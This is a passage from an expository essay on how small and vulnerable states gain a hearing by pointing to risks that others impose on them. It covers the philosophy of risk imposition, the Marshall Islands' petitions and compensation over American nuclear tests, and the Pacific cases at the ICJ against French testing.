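# Small and vulnerable states as moral leaders in nuclear, climate and AI diplomacy

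## How imposed risk can give a weak state a hearing

By the usual measures of power, small island states are the weakest in the world. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, the Marshall Islands about 40,000 and Vanuatu about 300,000, and none could threaten a large country with force or loss of trade. Yet such states have helped to set the agenda on nuclear weapons and climate change. Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations (UN) in 1954 over American nuclear tests on their atolls, and in 2025 the UN's principal court delivered an opinion on climate change for which Vanuatu had campaigned. On both subjects, the islanders based their case on a danger that other countries had created. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be similar, since only a few countries build the most capable systems and the rest would share in any harm.

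An imposed risk is a chance of harm that one party creates for another who has not agreed to bear it. A state that has suffered such harm, or is vulnerable to it, may therefore gain moral standing, meaning a hearing that its size would not have earned.

A small state may want to be heard, to change the rules or to change a powerful state's conduct, and accounts of small-state diplomacy often fail to distinguish these results. A state is heard when other governments put its complaint on an agenda and answer it. It changes the rules when its claim is adopted in a treaty, a resolution, a court's interpretation of the law or an organisation's procedures. It changes conduct when a powerful state stops a test, cuts its emissions or pays for damage, and would not otherwise have done so. Any of these can happen without the others. Changes in conduct are the hardest to prove because a government that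 gives way usually had other reasons for doing so.

### Where small states count

Small states carry more weight in some institutions than in others, in large part because of how each institution makes decisions. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote, so Nauru's counts for as much as India's. Most resolutions need a simple majority, and those on important questions, such as peace and security, need two-thirds of the states voting. A small state that wants a resolution usually begins by forming a core group of states to draft the text and gather support for it. But Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind states, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto there.

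The UN climate talks work by consensus, because the parties have never agreed on a rule for voting. A decision passes when nobody formally objects. In principle this gives Tuvalu a veto, along with every oil exporter, but a chair can override a lone objector, as happened in Cancún in 2010 when the chair declared a consensus over Bolivia's protest. It is much harder to override an objection from forty states.

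*Norm entrepreneurship and diffusion 'from below' in international organisations* (Corbett, Xu and Weller 2019) follows small states through several institutions, and two of its cases show how much procedure matters. The World Trade Organization also decides by consensus, so governments needed every member's agreement to open a new round of trade talks. Barbados, leading the small states, asked for a work programme on small economies, and the declaration that opened the round at Doha in 2001 established one. At the World Bank, where votes are weighted, the governing committee broadly accepted a report on the problems of small states but declined to create a new category that would have treated them like the poorest countries. Corbett and colleagues suggest that weighted voting may explain the different outcomes. Cost may also have played a part, since a work programme costs far less than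 cheap loans.

Courts offer another route. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague is the UN's principal court, with fifteen judges and two kinds of proceeding. A contentious case is a lawsuit between states that requires both to consent and ends in a binding judgment. A state can consent for a single dispute, by joining a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or through a standing declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, often with exceptions. The claimant files an application and may ask for provisional measures, interim orders that protect its rights while the case runs. The respondent may then object that it never consented, or that no legal dispute existed between the two states when the case began. The judges rule on the substance only if the claim survives these objections. If the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can turn to the Security Council, but there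 too a permanent member can veto action.

An advisory opinion is the Court's non-binding answer to a legal question from the General Assembly or another authorised body. A single state cannot request one, but the Court can give one without any state's consent. Once the Assembly has voted to send a question, governments file written statements and argue at hearings, and by its own practice the Court refuses to answer only for compelling reasons. A small state with a grievance against a great power can therefore pursue either a binding judgment, which it may never obtain, or an advisory opinion, which is authoritative but not binding.

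Much of the law in these proceedings concerns the duty to prevent transboundary harm. Under this rule of customary law (law that grows out of the settled practice of states), a state must take due care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm abroad. Arbitrators gave a well-known early statement of the idea in 1941, when they ruled on fumes from a smelter at Trail, Canada, that had damaged land in the United States. The standard of care is due diligence, which means judges look at what a state did to prevent harm rather than whether harm occurred. A government that supervised a dangerous plant properly has met its duty even if the plant later leaks.

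### The argument from imposed risk

A state that complains of an imposed risk makes five claims:

1. An identifiable party creates the danger.
2. An identifiable party bears it.
3. Those who bear it did not consent and gain little from the activity.
4. The evidence of danger is credible.
5. The remedy lies with the party that creates the danger.

If any of these conditions is missing, the state no longer has the same complaint. An island devastated by an earthquake has a claim on other people's generosity, but nobody to accuse. If a danger threatens all countries equally, none has a special right to speak about it. A government that leased out land for a mine and collected the rent will find it hard to protest about the dust. If the evidence is weak, the accused state can dispute the facts for years without having to address the question of blame. And if the people at risk could protect themselves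 cheaply, others will tell them to do so.

Each of the five is a matter of degree. A danger is easier to trace to one government exploding one bomb than to two centuries of emissions from every industrial country. Burns and sickness are easier to show than harm that is only forecast.

### When it is wrong to impose a risk

The argument assumes that people have some right not to be endangered by others. If that right had no exceptions, it would forbid nearly everything. Anyone who drives through a town, for example, slightly raises the chance that its residents will die that day, and the residents have not agreed to that risk. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. A government accused of endangering its neighbours can use it to argue that all states impose some risk on others, so it should not be singled out.

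Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, goes through the obvious ways out and finds them wanting. One could say that the right applies only above a certain probability of harm. But a theory of rights that counts the theft of a penny as a violation has no principled place to draw such a line, as Robert Nozick had pointed out in 1974. One could ask for everybody's actual consent, but then each person would hold a veto over everyone else's car and chimney. (Among states this second objection loses some of its force. There are fewer than two hundred of them and they consent to things by treaty all the time, although a veto for each over every other's emissions would still bring industry to a halt.)

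Engineers and economists commonly use a third method: they add up the expected harms and benefits and allow whichever option has the best balance. Hansson objects with the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 0.9 chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10 respectively, so by this method the manager should send him in. Hansson grants that the method is a fairly safe way to keep the number of deaths down, but he denies that reason requires following it, since a manager might refuse out of fairness to the repairman, who would carry almost the whole risk.

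Hansson's own answer starts from a right against exposure to risk, which a benefit to somebody else is not enough to override. A benefit to the exposed person is enough, but if nothing else counted, strangers could not drive past her house. So he also allows exchanges of risk. I may endanger you by driving if you may endanger me in the same way, and people may also trade unlike risks, as when each of two towns lives beside a factory that supplies the other. These exchanges could still permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and ends up barely better off than it would be alone. Hansson therefore adds a condition of justice, so that an exposure is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

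Suppose that an industry earns each of a large country's 100 million people $100 a year, and that it exposes each of the 50,000 people on a distant island to a one-in-10,000 chance of dying from it each year. On average, five islanders would die each year. At $10 million a life, the annual loss would be $50 million and the gain $10 billion, so the industry would be justified 200 times over if only the totals mattered. It fails Hansson's rule because the islanders bear the risk and receive nothing. The large country could perhaps satisfy the rule without closing the industry, by cutting the risk or sharing the proceeds. Paying every islander $5,000 a year would cost $250 million, or 2.5 per cent of the gain.

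Hansson's rule does not require the islanders to agree to the payment, so it is weaker than the argument from imposed risk, in which their refusal counts. Its verdict also depends heavily on how broadly one defines the system. In the gas leak, if only one repairman in a thousand ever gets such a call, each of them enters the trade with a 0.0009 chance of dying this way. That is slightly less than the risk to each neighbour, and sending the man in begins to look like part of a fair bargain. A powerful state can similarly argue that the islanders also benefit from the medicines, aircraft and export markets of an industrial world, and that these benefits offset the risk. Hansson calls his criterion preliminary, and governments would disagree about what "equitable" means.

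In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek (2012) asks why imposing a risk needs justification if nobody gets hurt. A drunk driver who reaches home without hitting anyone seems to have wronged the people she nearly hit. Oberdiek argues that the wrong is a loss of autonomy. A hidden trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it, and a risk can take away a person's options in the same way. The idea fits some island cases well. If fallout makes a lagoon unsafe to fish, the people who live beside it have lost a place to fish before anyone falls ill.

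Oberdiek's view that risk curtails a person's options fits other cases badly. Anthony Sebok, in a review on Jotwell, a site for legal scholars, imagines someone who points a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at an unsuspecting diner and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the diner goes on eating. It is hard to say which option the diner lost. Kenneth Simons (2018), in *The Morality of Risking*, also on Jotwell, describes a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient, where it may cause fatal bleeding at any time whatever the patient does. None of the patient's choices has become more dangerous than another, yet the surgeon has plainly put him at risk. People on the invented island are in the patient's position if the danger is the same for all of them however they live. Oberdiek concedes in a note that not every risk curtails a person's options.

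Simons reports that Oberdiek's later book adds a test under which a risk is permissible if no single person, weighing her own gains and losses, could reasonably reject the principle that allows it. The islanders could reject the industry on those terms, so Oberdiek and Hansson agree in that case. In the gas leak, the test seems to favour the repairman because his complaint is far greater than any one neighbour's, even though sparing him means about nine more expected deaths. To avoid forbidding too much, Oberdiek lets people count the benefits they get from all activities with a similar risk profile. Simons wonders whether this brings back the adding-up across people that Oberdiek set out to avoid.

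Philosophers have not settled the matter. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines probability thresholds and duties of compensation as ways to save the right against risk imposition, and concludes that the problem of paralysis looks fatal to it without an adequate account of the threshold. Smith (2024), in *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*, proposes rethinking risk by separating a harm's probability from how far it would depart from the normal course of things. Endörfer considers compensation an important part of any compromise between banning useful but risky activities and simply allowing them. Compensation works for losses that money can make good. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what anyone could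 realistically repair. The loss of a whole country's territory would seem to be such a harm.

A small state's diplomats can make a fairly modest complaint, that the state never accepted the terms on which it bears a danger and does not fairly benefit from that danger, without claiming that nobody may ever endanger it. On the invented island, the two main theories support this complaint for different reasons.

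### How political scientists explain small-state influence

Scholars of international relations long assumed that few would listen to a small state, however good its argument. In the older view, which Corbett and colleagues illustrate with Robert Keohane's essays of 1969 and 1971, small states had influence when an American crusade gave America's allies something to bargain with, or when large states let small ones act together to shape international attitudes. More recent scholars credit small states with a larger part in their own success.

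One explanation is norm entrepreneurship, in which a state proposes a new standard of proper behaviour and persuades others to adopt it, often by arguing that it follows from something they already accept. Small island developing states (SIDS) are a UN grouping of small island and low-lying coastal countries that share economic and environmental vulnerabilities. They argued that two accepted principles, the equality of sovereign states and the right to development, meant that international bodies could not treat Tuvalu and Brazil as the same kind of developing country.

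Their numbers also help small states get a hearing. Island states make up a fifth of the UN's membership, according to *Sustaining Development in Small Islands* (Bishop, Bouhia and colleagues, 2025), and most of them negotiate on climate through one body, the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). Small states' votes can matter even in small elections. A former medical official told Corbett and colleagues that Europe's smallest countries, including San Marino and Monaco, obtained their own World Health Organization programme because the regional director was seeking another term and the eight states had eight votes.

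Expertise can partly make up for size, but only if a state has someone at the negotiations. AOSIS has no secretariat and relies heavily on free technical advice, yet a few skilled diplomats served it better in the intensive climate sessions of the early 1990s than large bureaucratic teams might have. At the UN's intellectual property agency, by contrast, many small states find the work too technical and too remote from their concerns. They rarely engage, and they have not gained comparable standing there. This matters for any new technical subject, because many small states have a mission in New York but few staff to spare for anything else.

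Small states can also draw on the power of a bolder ally. When the UN drew up the list of SIDS in the early 1990s, one official set the population limit at ten million so that it would include Cuba. The official later told Corbett and colleagues that Cuba's diplomats were hard to intimidate and could take the blame when the islands held out against Western governments.

Corbett and colleagues combine several of these elements in what they call the competent performance of vulnerability. Small states describe their weakness in terms that others already accept, act as a bloc that can threaten to withhold consent, and take part in the daily work of drafting, chairing and attending. "Performance" does not mean that the weakness is fake. "Competent" means that the claim comes through the right channels and in the right language, because otherwise it would sound like whining. States normally try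 to rise in rank, but these states gain trade concessions, cheap finance and seats on boards by insisting on how low they stand.

The study's evidence is 89 interviews, 68 of them with diplomats from small and vulnerable states or with the international officials who deal with them, checked against minutes and voting records. People tend to remember their own campaigns as decisive, so the interviews probably overstate the strategy's success somewhat. The study best explains the spread of a label and the groupings attached to it, which changed the rules of organisations but is little evidence of how great powers behave. Vulnerability is also a broader claim than imposed risk, because it includes problems nobody inflicted, such as Barbados's narrow range of exports. A state that cites its small economy is asking for help, while a state that cites someone else's bombs or emissions is making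 an accusation, and governments may well find it easier to be generous than to admit fault. Lee and Smith (2010) argue in *Small state discourses in the international political economy* that talk of inherent vulnerability presents small states as a problem to solve and draws attention away from the unequal power that puts them in difficulty.

Sceptics go further and argue that great powers tolerate moral leadership by small states only as long as it demands little of them. The record up to 2019 fits this view fairly well. Small states had won conferences, working groups, seats on the boards of climate funds and a good deal of treaty language, all of which large states could grant without giving up much. But they had not won compensation for climate damage, which Corbett and colleagues call the holy grail of the vulnerability claim and which could have cost the large emitters a great deal.

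The sceptical account leaves out that small states had to fight even for concessions that required little of powerful states. A Caribbean diplomat remembered hearing for years that the UN would never create another category of countries. Persistence and organisation seem to decide which of these modest demands succeed, while the amount powerful states are willing to give up limits what can succeed at all. Powerful states can also become less willing to make concessions. Bishop and colleagues attribute much of what the islands gained to an international order whose main norms, such as sovereign equality and non-interference, left small states room to choose their own course. By their account, those norms were under severe strain by the end of the 2000s, and the world has been harsher to small islands since.

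## The Marshall Islands and the legacy of American nuclear tests

The Marshall Islands have probably brought the United Nations the clearest complaint by any small country about a risk that others imposed on it. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons at Bikini and Enewetak, two of the country's low coral atolls. It was the only government that tested there, and it had moved the landowners away. The Marshallese first petitioned the UN in 1954, before they had their own state, and their representatives were still asking it for help in the autumn of 2026.

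### The trusteeship

American forces captured the islands from Japan in the Second World War. In 1946 the US Navy moved the people of Bikini off their atoll, and the first tests followed that July, before anyone had settled who would govern the territory. In April 1947 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 21 (1947)* approved a trusteeship, in which one country governs a territory under UN supervision and prepares its people to govern themselves.

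Article 6 of the trusteeship agreement required the United States to protect the inhabitants' health and to protect them against the loss of their lands and resources. Article 5 required it to see that the territory played its part in maintaining international peace and security, and allowed it to build bases and station forces there. Neither article mentions weapons tests. Nobody could amend the terms without US consent. The United States could also close areas for security reasons and decide how far UN supervision applied inside them, so it could limit the UN's ability to check whether the islanders were being protected.

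### Castle Bravo

The worst contamination came from Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that the United States conducted at Bikini on 1 March 1954. Its yield was nearly 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The wind carried radioactive debris over inhabited atolls to the east, especially Rongelap and Utirik. Danity Laukon, a Marshallese campaigner whose mother grew up on Utirik, told Te Ao Māori News, in *Marshall Islands nuclear legacy threatens Pacific communities decades later* (2026), that children mistook the ash for snow and played in it, and that soon their skin burned and their hair fell out.

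American commanders first evacuated their own servicemen from a neighbouring atoll. They reached Rongelap about two days after the explosion and Utirik after about three. American doctors later estimated that people on Rongelap had by then received a whole-body dose of about 1.75 gray, and people on Utirik about 0.14. A gray measures the energy that the body absorbs from radiation. One gray can cause radiation sickness, and four or five received quickly will kill about half of those who go untreated. The estimates exclude the dose from radioactive iodine, which people swallowed with food and water and which collects in the thyroid gland.

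The best-documented later harm was also to the thyroid. Doctors who followed the Rongelap people for decades found thyroid nodules in most of those who had been under ten in 1954. In a much wider survey, *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007) screened 3,709 Marshallese born before Bravo, 60 per cent of those still alive, and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers, or about eight per thousand people. Screening picks up small tumours that would otherwise go unnoticed, so the figure does not by itself show how many cancers the fallout caused. Laukon also describes miscarriages, stillbirths and babies born with terrible deformities. Such testimony is harder to check, although mothers had reason to distrust the officials who told them that nothing was wrong.

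According to Te Ao Māori News, documents declassified in 1994 revealed that the Bravo test had contaminated far more atolls than the American government had publicly acknowledged. The government had caused the contamination and also held the measurements of it, which affected every later argument about compensation.

### The petition of 1954

The Marshallese completed their petition on 20 April 1954, seven weeks after Bravo. It carried the names of 100 islanders and the eleven members of a committee that acted for the Marshallese Congress between sessions. Most of the eleven held public posts under the American administration. They included a district judge, a magistrate and the superintendent of schools, Dwight Heine. Heine told a reporter that he had worked on the text for nearly a month and decided that it had too many "dangers", so he found "lethal" in a dictionary.

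The full text survives in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954). The petitioners first assure the UN that they are not repudiating the United States, whose administration they call by far the most agreeable in their memory. They then describe the burns, nausea, hair loss and low blood counts on Rongelap and Utirik, followed by the loss of land. The Japanese had taken the best parts of six atolls for fortifications, the American military was keeping Kwajalein Island, and the people of Bikini and Enewetak were living elsewhere because of the tests. Now the people of Rongelap and Utirik had lost their homes too. The petitioners called land "the very life of the people", more than a place to grow food or bury the dead.

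They made two requests. They asked first for an immediate end to all experiments with lethal weapons in the area. If the tests should prove absolutely necessary for the well-being of everyone in the world, and no other site was available, they asked instead for four things:

- the removal of people and their valuables to a safe distance before each explosion
- instruction in safety for everyone living in the area
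- enough money to pay for land, houses and possessions that people had to leave
- training for Marshallese medical workers in detecting and avoiding the dangers.

The request for safety instruction included the example of Rongelap, where people had drunk the island's water after radioactive dust settled in it, because nobody had told them not to.

The petition was shrewd for people with so little power, since no American official could call it hostile or extreme. But its second request also gave the United States a way to refuse the first politely. The State Department's *Marshallese Petition* (1954), a draft reply from early May, called the petitioners' suggestions "eminently reasonable" and praised their restraint. Officials agreed to precautions and training, and promised that nobody displaced by the tests would lose money as a result. They refused to stop testing, and presented continued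 tests as something the petitioners had themselves allowed for. The draft also described Bravo's aftermath more favorably than the facts warranted. It said that the 236 exposed islanders were moved as soon as their exposure was apparent, and that there was no medical reason to expect permanent after-effects.

Diplomats heavily revised this draft before the American mission released a statement on 14 May, according to the State Department's *The United States position regarding the petition of certain Marshall Islands inhabitants*. They kept the promise about money, and Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, repeated it in public.

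### How the Trusteeship Council answered

The petition went to the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that supervised trust territories. Half of its twelve members administered such territories, including Britain, which was developing its own hydrogen bomb. Heine flew to New York and spoke in July. A State Department official who followed the meetings described him as an effective spokesman for his own people, but also for the American administration and the "free world".

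The Council considered three drafts. The Soviet Union wanted the Council to tell the United States to stop testing. India wanted the General Assembly to ask the ICJ whether the tests were legal, and the United States to suspend them until the Court replied. Belgium, France and Britain proposed allowing tests to continue with careful precautions. Gerig's memorandum in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests* records the votes. The Soviet draft won only its sponsor's vote. The main paragraphs of the Indian draft received two votes in favor and seven against, with three abstentions. The three-power draft passed by nine votes to three.

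The UN Trusteeship Council adopted this text on 15 July as resolution 1082, *Petition from the Marshallese people* (1954). It recommended that if the United States considered further tests necessary for world peace and security, it should take precautions, including those the petitioners had requested, to ensure that no inhabitant was endangered again. The second Marshallese request applied only if the tests were absolutely necessary for the whole world, and the Council left the United States to judge whether they were. The Soviet delegate tried again the next day with an amendment to the Council's annual report, but the Council rejected it by nine votes to one.

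India's proposal worried the American government far more than these votes suggest. Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, advised in *Reference of Legal Questions re Marshall Islands Nuclear Tests to ICJ* (1954) that the American legal position was "not invincible" and that the government should make every effort to keep the question away from the Court. India was expected to take the question to the General Assembly next, and Meeker saw no legal ground for keeping it off the agenda. He looked instead at the voting rules, under which the Assembly probably needed a two-thirds majority to send the question to the Court, although there were precedents for a simple majority.

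The State Department's instructions to the American delegation, *India's Proposed Move to Have the General Assembly Seek an Advisory Opinion*, followed the same plan. Delegates were to allow a debate, because blocking it would annoy even friendly governments, but to insist on a two-thirds majority for any referral to the Court. The tests had to continue, and officials did not want to defy "even an advisory opinion of the Court" if it went against them. India did not raise the matter at that session, but the instructions are good evidence that a great power could accept a debate calmly and still fear a non-binding legal opinion.

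The petition affected what American officials did. In November a British minister told Parliament that the United States had accepted the Council's recommendation on precautions (Hansard, 1954). Lodge, at the US Mission to the United Nations (1954), had already urged Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to keep the promises made to the islanders, arguing that American diplomacy at the UN depended on it. In September the State Department (1954) passed the same message to the government's nuclear authorities. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the petition, since fallout from Bravo had also hit a Japanese fishing boat and caused an uproar in Japan.

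### What the 1956 petition added

When the Marshallese learned of a new series of tests, the same committee wrote again on 9 March 1956 and gave the letter to a UN mission visiting the islands. McCool (1956) circulated the letter and the draft American reply within the US Atomic Energy Commission in *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions*.

The committee repeated its requests of 1954 and reported their results so far. The first had failed, since another test was coming. The second had been more successful, and the committee praised the housing and medical care the Rongelap people were receiving. But two years after Bravo they were still living on the small island of Ejit, and ten years after the first tests the owners of Bikini and Enewetak had neither regained their land nor been compensated for it.

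American officials drafted a long, courteous answer. They wrote that President Eisenhower had personally decided on the new tests after a search found no other technically suitable site. They said that staff would monitor radiation on 16 islands, aircraft would follow the clouds, and no test would go ahead if it might affect anyone outside the danger area. They conceded that the Marshallese had cause for dissatisfaction over land, as not one claim in their district had been settled. On the main question, they declared further tests "absolutely necessary for the eventual well-being of all the people of this world", quoting the petitioners' own condition.

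In the Council, India's V. K. Krishna Menon argued that nobody should test such weapons in a trust territory, because it belonged to no single country and was the responsibility of the UN. His side lost by nine votes to four, but the Council recommended urgent steps to settle the Bikini and Enewetak claims. That November the administration reached agreements with both communities, and the Bikinians' was worth about $325,000. The Rongelap people went home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared the atoll was still unsafe. American officials reportedly suspended Heine from his job over the second petition. Testing in the islands ended in 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a moratorium for their own reasons.

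### Settlement and compensation

In the early 1980s, people from Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap, Utirik and other atolls were suing the United States in American courts for more than $5 billion while their leaders negotiated independence. Those negotiations led to the Compact of Free Association, which took effect in 1986. Under the compact, the Marshall Islands govern themselves and receive American aid, their citizens may live and work in the United States, and the American government is responsible for their defence.

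In Section 177 of the Compact, the United States accepted responsibility for compensating Marshallese citizens for the tests. Under the separate *Section 177 Agreement*, it paid $150 million into a fund meant to address past, present and future consequences "in perpetuity". In return, the agreement settled all claims and ended the lawsuits. *Marshall Islands*, a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, dates the payment to 30 October 1986 and describes a 15-year schedule for spending it on claims and on regular payments to the four worst-affected atolls. The two governments also created a Nuclear Claims Tribunal in the Marshall Islands to decide what individuals and communities should receive.

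The Nuclear Claims Tribunal soon awarded far more than the fund could pay. Briscoe (2025), in *International Law News*, puts its awards at over $91 million for personal injury and $2.3 billion for property damage. The Tribunal set net compensation for Bikini at $563,315,500, including $33.8 million for the hardship its people suffered in exile. The Bikinians later told an American court that they had received about $2.3 million of this award.

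| | Awarded | Paid by the Tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal injury, all claimants | over $91 million | the larger part |
| Property, people of Bikini | $563.3 million | about $2.3 million |
| Property, all atolls | $2.3 billion | under $4 million |

The awards total about 16 times the original $150 million, and the fund was empty by 2009. The last column leaves out the fund's regular payments to the four communities. The American government also spent money on medical care, resettlement and clean-up. The Congressional Research Service (2005) gives an official estimate of $531 million for compensation and assistance between 1958 and 2004. American officials can therefore truthfully say that they have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the islands, even though the Marshallese have never received most of what the Tribunal awarded.

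Under the agreement, the Marshallese government could ask for more only by petitioning Congress, and only if new injuries came to light that nobody could reasonably have identified in 1986 and that made the settlement plainly inadequate. It filed a petition in 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress* lists the requests, which included further compensation, medical care, health facilities and radiation monitoring. The documents released in 1994 gave the petitioners a good argument, because they had signed the settlement without knowing how widely the fallout had spread.

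The State Department nevertheless concluded in a report sent to Congress in 2005 that the facts did not amount to changed circumstances, and Congress provided no new settlement. The people of Bikini and Enewetak went back to court. American officials maintained that the money paid in 1986 was a full and final settlement, RNZ reported in *Nuclear claims tribunal awards compensation to Marshalls atoll*. The courts dismissed the suits, and in 2010 the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

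The Compact's funding provisions came up for renewal in 2023, which gave the Marshallese some bargaining power. The United States wanted to keep its missile range at Kwajalein and its right to exclude other countries' forces from the islands while China was courting Pacific governments. In September 2022 the Marshallese called off a round of talks because the Americans had brought no proposal on the nuclear legacy. Under the agreement that Congress approved in March 2024, they receive about $2.3 billion over 20 years. About $700 million of this goes into a trust fund that their government can use to help communities affected by the tests, among other needs. That sum is several times the 1986 settlement, but it is aid, and the American government did not reopen the legal claims.

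### Return to the United Nations

In October 2022, with the Compact talks unfinished, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on the nuclear legacy without a vote. It asked the UN human rights office to help the Marshall Islands and to report on the obstacles its people faced. In August 2024 the Marshallese government also asked the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political body, for support, as PINA reported in *Marshall Islands wants Forum support on nuclear legacies and human rights* (2024).

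The UN human rights office presented its latest report in Geneva around the start of October 2026. *Insulele pe care SUA și-au testat armele nucleare*, a HotNews.ro article, relays a Reuters account of the meeting. UN officials called the human cost of the tests serious and lasting, and found that the islanders still had no fair remedy. They cited high rates of cancer, families still living away from contaminated land, and the shame attached to survivors, whom some neighbours call "poisoned people". They asked the United States to provide medical care as a form of reparation and to declassify all its information about the tests. David Anitok, a Marshallese senator, told the Council that the continued denial of proper redress had forced his country to ask for help.

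The American seat was empty because the United States had withdrawn from the Council the year before. The US government has said in the past that it settled every claim and provided more than $600 million. In 1954 American diplomats had to sit through the Soviet and Indian speeches, defend the tests and promise precautions. By staying away, the United States avoided having to answer its critics this time, and the Council cannot make it pay compensation.

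Marshallese leaders have also moved closer to their neighbours' position on nuclear weapons. In March 2025 the government signed the Treaty of Rarotonga, the 1985 agreement that made the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone and bans members from making nuclear weapons or letting others station them on their territory. Pacific states reaffirmed their nuclear-free position in June 2026, according to PINA's *Pacific reaffirms Nuclear-Free stance as Rarotonga Treaty marks 40 Years* (2026). However, the Marshall Islands have not joined the global treaty banning nuclear weapons.

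### Dependence on the responsible state

The Marshallese case meets all five conditions of the argument from imposed risk. The United States alone created the danger, and American doctors recorded the names of the people exposed to it. Nobody could deny the burns of 1954, although the later illnesses could be disputed. Only the American government had the records, money and technical means to remedy the harm.

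Consent is the only condition on which the United States had much of a reply. American officials held that the tests protected the whole free world, including the Marshallese, and that no place under American control was less dangerous. The second claim may well have been true, since so few people lived nearby. But it rests on the total danger, and Hansson rejects arguments of that kind. The few thousand people who bore nearly all the danger had no vote in the matter.

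The islanders had a strong case, but their dependence on the United States is a large part of the reason they did not get a fuller remedy. In 1954 and 1956 the petitioners worked for the administration they were complaining about, which may explain why they took such care to praise it. In the 1980s Marshallese leaders had to negotiate compensation with the United States together with independence, aid and defence, so holding out for more on one put the others at risk. The settlement they accepted left the American Congress to decide any request for more money. In 2014 the country sued nuclear-armed states at the ICJ over disarmament rather than the damage to its own islands.

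Dependence only partly explains the difficulty of winning compensation, because large states resist paying it to almost anyone. The Marshallese also had some bargaining power despite their dependence. American officials turned them down in 2005, when their suffering was already as well documented as it was in 2023, when they obtained $700 million. By 2023 the United States had a rival in the Pacific and needed the Marshallese to sign an agreement.

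## Pacific states at the ICJ against nuclear testing and nuclear weapons, 1973 to 1996

In 1954 India wanted the ICJ to consider whether American tests in the Marshall Islands were legal, but American officials worked to keep the question from reaching the Court. No government brought nuclear testing before the Court until 1973, when Australia and New Zealand sued France. Over the next 23 years Pacific governments returned to the Court twice and wrote a regional treaty against nuclear weapons. The Disarmament and Security Centre, in *Aotearoa / New Zealand at the World Court*, counts 317 American, British and French tests in Pacific island states and Australia between 1945 and 1995.

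### The case against French atmospheric tests

France began testing nuclear weapons in its territory of French Polynesia in 1966. By the end of 1972 it had held atmospheric tests there in six different years, mostly at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of Australia. Most governments had by then joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allows nuclear tests only underground, but France had not.

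Australia and New Zealand each filed a contentious case against France on 9 May 1973. They first had to show that France had consented to the Court's jurisdiction. Six weeks before its first Pacific test, France had declared that it accepted that jurisdiction except in disputes over national defence. The claimants therefore relied mainly on the General Act of 1928, a League of Nations treaty on settling disputes, which France had joined in 1931. The French ambassador replied that the General Act had lapsed with the League and that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction. France did not attend the hearings.

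The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (New Zealand v. France), Interim Protection* (1973) sets out both sides' arguments about the danger. New Zealand claimed that the tests violated every country's right to an environment free of unjustified radioactive contamination, and its own right to keep fallout off its territory and off the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau, for which it was responsible. France had a good factual answer, since the claimants' own radiation scientists had concluded that the fallout had never endangered anyone's health in either country. France also dismissed fears about long-term effects as conjecture.

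New Zealand's lawyers argued that any extra radiation might do harm, that only some benefit could justify it, and that New Zealanders received no benefit from French bombs. They did not try to prove that anybody had fallen ill. Their argument comes close to Hansson's rule that an exposure to risk must work to the exposed person's advantage. It also suited a case in which the doses were tiny compared with those on Rongelap in 1954.

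On 22 June 1973 the judges granted interim measures to both claimants, each by eight votes to six. They told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the claimants' territory while the cases continued. They found that the evidence did not exclude the possibility of irreparable damage, but they did not find that the fallout was dangerous. France held another series of tests that July and August, and one more between June and September 1974. Australia called the tests a clear and deliberate breach of the order, which the Court had no means of enforcing.

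### Fiji's attempt to join

Fiji had been independent for less than three years when it asked to intervene in Australia's case. Its application of 16 May 1973 is the clearest statement of the argument from imposed risk in these proceedings. The Government of Fiji (1973) reported that on one day in September 1966, radioactivity in the air at Nadi reached about 50 times the average for that testing season. That same year, levels of radioactive iodine in milk in the capital, Suva, were among the highest recorded in the southern hemisphere. Fijians also feared for the fish they depended on for food.

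Fiji had already told France in 1971 that nothing could justify exposing the peoples of the South Pacific to more radiation "against their will", even if the amount stayed within official limits. The following year, its diplomats asked at the UN why France, if the tests were as harmless as it claimed, held them about as far as possible from its own territory and people. Fiji had protested twice, sponsored UN resolutions and, in June 1972, closed its airspace to French military aircraft and its ports to any French naval vessels that might be connected with the tests.

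In July 1973, the International Court of Justice voted eight to five to postpone Fiji's application to intervene in Australia's case against France until it had decided whether it had jurisdiction over Australia's claim (*Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France), Application to Intervene*, 1973). Australia's case ended the next year and Fiji's application lapsed with it, so the judges never heard Fiji's case.

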